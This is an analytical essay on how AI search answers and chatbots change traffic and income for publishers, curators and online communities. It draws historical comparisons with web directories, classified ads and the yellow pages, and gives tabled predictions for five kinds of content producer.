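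AI weakens this defence of lists. People can now ask a chatbot what to read next and get a definite choice. ChatGPT did something similar with products, naming a favourite in most of the recommendations that researchers tested in September 2026. Curators could therefore face competition in an area that search engines had largely left to them.

### Comparing the two changes

| Question | From directories to search | From search links to AI answers | Does the comparison hold? |
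|---|---|---|---|
| Who loses? | Directories, a rival intermediary | Curators, and publishers whose pages supply the answers | Only for curators |
| Does the winner need the loser's work? | A little, because editors' links helped with ranking | Yes, especially for new facts | Weakly |
| Did users choose it? | Some did, and others got it through Yahoo | Google added it to its results, but people chose chatbots | Partly |
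| Did users find it better? | Probably, since it was faster and the pages were as relevant | No measurable gain in satisfaction with AI Overviews | Weakly |
| How many competitors were there? | Several large search engines | One dominant search engine and several chatbots | No |
| What happened to publishers' visits? | They probably rose | They fell | No |

Google could probably have ranked pages without directory editors' links, but AI services depend heavily on publishers. M.G. Siegler, a technology writer, argues that AI tools will need a constant supply of fresh information to replace search, and he connects this need to the deals AI companies have been signing with major publishers.

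This need limits how far AI can displace publishers as a group, but it gives little protection to a single publisher whose facts are available elsewhere. Some publishers are still considering a boycott. Neil Vogel, chief executive of People Inc., said that blocking Google entirely was "100% on the table", according to The Ringer (2026). *Time*, by contrast, makes a stripped-down version of its articles for AI crawlers.

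Users' choices are harder to compare. Although some people chose Google in 2000, many first saw its results because Yahoo had put them on its own site. In October 2002 Yahoo moved its editors' listings aside without asking readers. Google made a similar change in 2024 when it put AI Overviews at the top of its own page.

People who dislike AI Overviews can change search engines. According to MacKenzie, Mozilla has repeatedly tried other default search engines in Firefox, and many users switched back to Google, often almost immediately. So people will act when they care enough. But staying with Google doesn't show that people like its overviews, because they may tolerate them for the ordinary results. Chatbot use is better evidence of demand, since people have to seek chatbots out. Communications of the ACM links the growth of chatbots to Google's share of the search market falling below 90%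 for the first time since 2015.

Publishers had more alternatives around 2000, when Yahoo used four suppliers of search results in turn. A site that ranked badly on one search engine might do well on another. By contrast, the court that ruled against Google in 2024 put Google's share of general searches in the United States at 89.2%, and at 94.9% on mobile devices. More competition might not bring back lost visits, but it could help publishers with exclusive material, since several companies would bid for that material.

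Publishers probably gained visits when readers moved from directories to search, because a search engine could send people to any page on a site, even a site that no editor had listed. Nobody ran an experiment to test this. Ingram, in *If AI helps to kill the open web what will replace it?*, recalls that search let people publish for almost nothing and reach readers around the world. He credits this system with helping new publishers such as Mashable and Gigaom, where he used to work. But the web was gaining users quickly, so publishers would have gained visitors even if directories had stayed dominant.

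For AI, the best evidence is the experiment in which overviews reduced clicks from Google to outside sites by roughly a sixth. Columbia Journalism Review's *Traffic Apocalypse* (2025) reports Similarweb's estimate that worldwide search traffic fell by 15% over a year. The two figures are close, but Similarweb's also reflects causes other than overviews. Nick Fox, a Google executive whom Ingram quotes, insists that "the web is growing". Even if it is, more pages, some of them written by AI, don't necessarily mean more readers for each publisher.

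The history of directories is a reasonable guide to what may happen to people who choose and sort links, but a poor guide to what may happen to publishers. Publishers benefited from the move to search because it brought them visits. AI summaries take some of those visits away, so that earlier benefit should not reassure them.

### Classified ads, travel agents and the yellow pages

Calum Chace, who writes about AI, compares falling search traffic with the arrival of Craigslist and other classified-ad websites. He writes that these sites "hollowed out" local newspapers and trade magazines that relied on income from listings, but he gives no figures. Craigslist took away the advertisements that had helped pay for reporting, without reporting the news any better itself.

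If AI affects publishers as Craigslist did, a publisher could lose its best work even if no one copies it. Suppose a newspaper earns most of its search income from recipes, television schedules and explanations of common rules, and spends the money on a court reporter. Even if AI Overviews answered only the easy questions, the newspaper might still have to dismiss the reporter. Nothing similar happened to publishers when directories declined. The Craigslist comparison is limited, though, because AI services need newspapers' articles and Craigslist didn't.

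The National Research Council notes that travel agents and estate agents once tightly controlled information about fares, schedules and homes for sale, which customers couldn't look up for themselves. After this information went online, travel agents had to find other services to sell. But estate agents kept more of their work, because buyers in most places still needed someone with the keys to show them a house and guide them through the legal steps.

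If this pattern holds, a publisher would do best by offering something besides information, such as advice on a reader's own case or responsibility for getting it right. The directory case doesn't show this, because most directories had no second service to sell. But a publisher whose article appears in an AI summary may have nothing left to sell, whereas airlines still had seats.

Buchheit preferred to compare Google to the printed yellow pages, which it had replaced as the usual place to look up a business. In December 2022, he predicted that AI would replace Google in turn within "a year or two" by eliminating the results page, where it sold most of its advertisements. Yet Google earned nearly $200 billion from search advertising in 2024, according to MacKenzie, and the experiment on AI Overviews found no measurable loss of advertising clicks. Google has so far kept its position by putting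 AI answers on its own results page.

The Washington Post's *Will AI kill Google?* points out that people also expected Google to lose out when smartphones and social media arrived. Instead, more people came online and stayed longer, so other services could grow without taking anything from Google. But growth alone doesn't protect an older service, since the web's expansion in the late 1990s didn't save directories.

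The yellow pages comparison is more useful for the businesses that were listed. A plumber doesn't lose a customer when someone finds the number through Google instead of a phone book. Similarly, a chess club that wants new members can benefit from an AI answer that gives its meeting times, even if nobody visits its website. But a site that earns money only when people read its pages loses income when an AI answer replaces a visit.

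### Predictions for five kinds of producer

These predictions assume that Google keeps showing AI answers on at least as many searches as in early 2026, and that those answers send out about as many clicks as they do now.

| Producer | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| General explainers | They lose a large share of their search visits, and many that live on advertising shrink or close | Their search visits hold steady for a year while AI answers spread |
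| Link lists | Large general lists keep declining, while small ones with regular readers last | A large general directory wins back readers, or small lists lose their regulars to chatbots |
| Original reporting | It loses visits but earns more from licences and subscriptions than explainers do | AI companies stop paying for news and their answers stay just as current |
| Specialist databases | They lose casual visitors but keep most professional users | Professionals cancel because a chatbot is good enough |
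| Communities and named creators | They hold up better than anonymous sites | Their members leave as quickly as explainers' visitors do |

General explainers are the most exposed because their answers are often short and available on many other sites. World History Encyclopedia, which gets 80% of its traffic from Google, lost 25% of its visits one November after it began appearing in AI Overviews, according to TheWrap's *As AI Takes His Readers, This Leading History Publisher Wonders What's Next*. If its other visits stayed level, visits from Google fell by about 30%. These figures cover one month at one site, and a ranking change could have contributed to the drop.

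Wikipedia has lost less traffic. According to the Pew Research Center, the Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that people were viewing about 8% fewer pages than in the same months of 2024, and attributed the fall to generative AI and search summaries. This figure excludes views by bots and other software, which exceeded 88 billion in 2025. Wikipedia doesn't sell advertising, so the same loss would affect a commercial site's income sooner.

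Link lists last when the number of items is manageable and someone has a reason to maintain them, as is still true of Techmeme. A new service also has to keep out automated users. Digg, an old site where people voted on links, opened a public test version in January 2026 and closed it two months later. Spammers had arrived within hours, and its chief executive admitted that the company couldn't trust the site's votes, according to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*. Digg has since returned as an aggregator of news about AI. Its problem was that bots had made it impossible to tell what people liked, not that chatbots recommended better links. Anyone hoping to replace paid editors with readers' votes faces the same problem.

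Original reporting should keep more of its value because somebody has to discover a fact before a model can repeat it. Even so, traffic fell in a year by about 30% at CNN and around 40% at Business Insider and HuffPost, according to Similarweb figures cited in Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025). The comparison period was in an American election year, when interest in news was unusually high, so AI probably caused only part of the loss.

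Condé Nast, which owns *Vogue* and the *New Yorker*, has already had teams prepare forecasts for a time when search brings no visitors, according to Digiday's *Publishers brace themselves for the zero-click era amid Google's AI search overhaul*. Google's licensing pilot fits the prediction about licences. But if the licensing money goes mainly to well-known companies, many local newspapers could lose their search visitors and get nothing in return.

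Specialists and the public have different search needs. The National Research Council notes that medical and legal databases assumed trained users who knew the field's vocabulary, while the public relied on general search tools. A lawyer has to check the actual judgment before citing it in court, and a mistake could have serious consequences. Someone who is curious about the case may be content with a summary.

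The evidence here is thin. The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), a blog about academic publishing, calls zero-click search "the biggest threat currently faced by scholarly publishers". This is one writer's opinion and concerns journals more than databases, but it suggests how the prediction could fail. University libraries pay for many of these services, and if fewer people use one because of AI answers, a library may cancel it even though a few specialists still need it.

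Communities that people visit mainly to talk to each other should do better than Stack Overflow did. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) compares ordinary Reddit communities, which AI Overviews can draw on, with adult ones, which Google leaves out of overviews.

| Daily average per community | Before overviews | After overviews | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments, ordinary communities | 105.4 | 114.5 | +9% |
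| Comments, adult communities | 32.3 | 28.8 | −11% |
| Commenters, ordinary communities | 53.6 | 60.0 | +12% |
| Commenters, adult communities | 12.95 | 12.66 | −2% |

These are simple averages, and the two kinds of community could have diverged for reasons unrelated to Google. Reddit also has a data-sharing agreement with Google, so a small independent forum might not see the same gain.

Named creators can also offer something that an anonymous explanation can't. Becky Kennedy, a psychologist who advises parents, has sold more than 100,000 subscriptions to her service Good Inside, which took in $34 million in a year, according to Fortune (2026). Subscribers can consult an AI model trained only on her advice, so she sells AI answers herself. The figures come from a commentary whose author appears to have a commercial interest in such services, and one very successful creator is weak evidence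 of how others would do.

The Scholarly Kitchen recommends that publishers rely on email lists, member sites and events, because these give them direct contact with their audience. Many creators don't have enough of that contact yet. The couple behind the recipe blog Inspired Taste described Google's business model as a "hostage situation". They have a recognisable name but still need Google to bring them new readers.
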